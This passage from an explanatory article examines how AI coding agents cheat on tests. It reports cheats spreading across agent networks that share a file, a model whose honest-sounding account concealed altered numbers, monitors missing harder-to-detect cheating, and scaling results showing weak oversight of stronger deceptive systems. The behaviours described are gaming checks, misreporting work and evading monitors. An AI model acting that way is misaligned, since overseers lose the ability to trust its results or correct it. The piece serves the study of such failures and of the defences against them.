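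The most important experiment for a multi-proxy defence used an AI reviewer as a second check. The reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed visible in a shared file, nearly always labelled "rejected". Another agent then saw each cheat there, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated themselves.

It isn't clear how much of the 34% came from seeing the rejected code, because agents that had seen no cheat still cheated about a third of the time when the instructions mentioned acceptance. In a more direct comparison, all agents saw the same accepted cheat, and some also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author. The line cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid found that most agents also copied a cheat with an automatic "rejected" label.

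Checks can fail more often when agents copy each other. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of inventing a particular cheat. If they work separately, one of them will cheat on average. If they share their work, there is a 63% chance that at least one invents it, and if a third of the others then copy it, more than thirty will cheat. A team's search is therefore stronger than that of its individual members, and a benchmark that tests agents one at a time won't measure the difference.

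Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% by that later round. Timing mattered in smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

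When the same networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, an agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. The habit depended mostly on the shared context, which developers control. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests experiments on whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop cheating from spreading.

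The swarm experiments don't fit either side's simplest explanation. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so training did not cause the rise in cheating from 7% to 94%. The agents had learned to go along with what the group seemed to permit, and in their written reasoning many cited the acceptance as a reason to copy. This looks more like the learned habits that Turner describes than a determined hunt for reward, but it still got a forbidden strategy past a rule and a reviewer.

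### When the checker is the weaker party

The cheating rates quoted so far count only detected cheating. In its study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI also warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often.

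A falling rate of reported cheating could mean that cheating has become harder to detect. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the older model's cheating but only 30% of the newer model's. The published rates would be 9% and 3%, so the newer model would appear to cheat a third as often.

Fable 5.2 nearly caused an error of this kind. When the automatic graders flagged some of its runs, peralice skimmed them and at first concluded that the graders had a bug, because the model's account of its solution sounded honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the code differed slightly from the ones the model had reported, and that the difference mattered. A person could easily understand the cheat, but finding it took more patience than a busy evaluator might have.

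*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. Language models of different strengths played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or defeat a stronger, deceptive opponent. The researchers rated general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points. They also considered chains of overseers, in which each helps to supervise a slightly stronger one. For a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated the following rates of successful oversight:

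| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Oversight succeeded even less often when the system was stronger still. Success also depended on the task, with oversight working about five times as often in debate as it did for code. The 10% success rate for code is discouraging for anyone who relies on AI reviewers to check a stronger coding agent.

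These games assume an opponent that is trying to deceive, and Turner, Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces one. If a model rarely tries to get past its overseer, catching only 10% of its attempts may be tolerable. For example, if a model plants a backdoor in one task in a million and its overseer misses 90% of them, about one task in 1.1 million ends with an undetected backdoor. If the model instead cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same overseer would miss more than half a million cheats in a million tasks.

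The low rates in Gray Swan's tests would settle the question if they also held for strategies that the evaluators could not recognize. No current benchmark can show that directly. ImpossibleBench comes closest, because any pass shows that the model cheated, whatever method it used, but it works only where experimenters can make honest success impossible. In hospital software or a year of drug research, honest success may be possible, so a developer has to judge whether to trust a good result from a system far more capable than its checkers.
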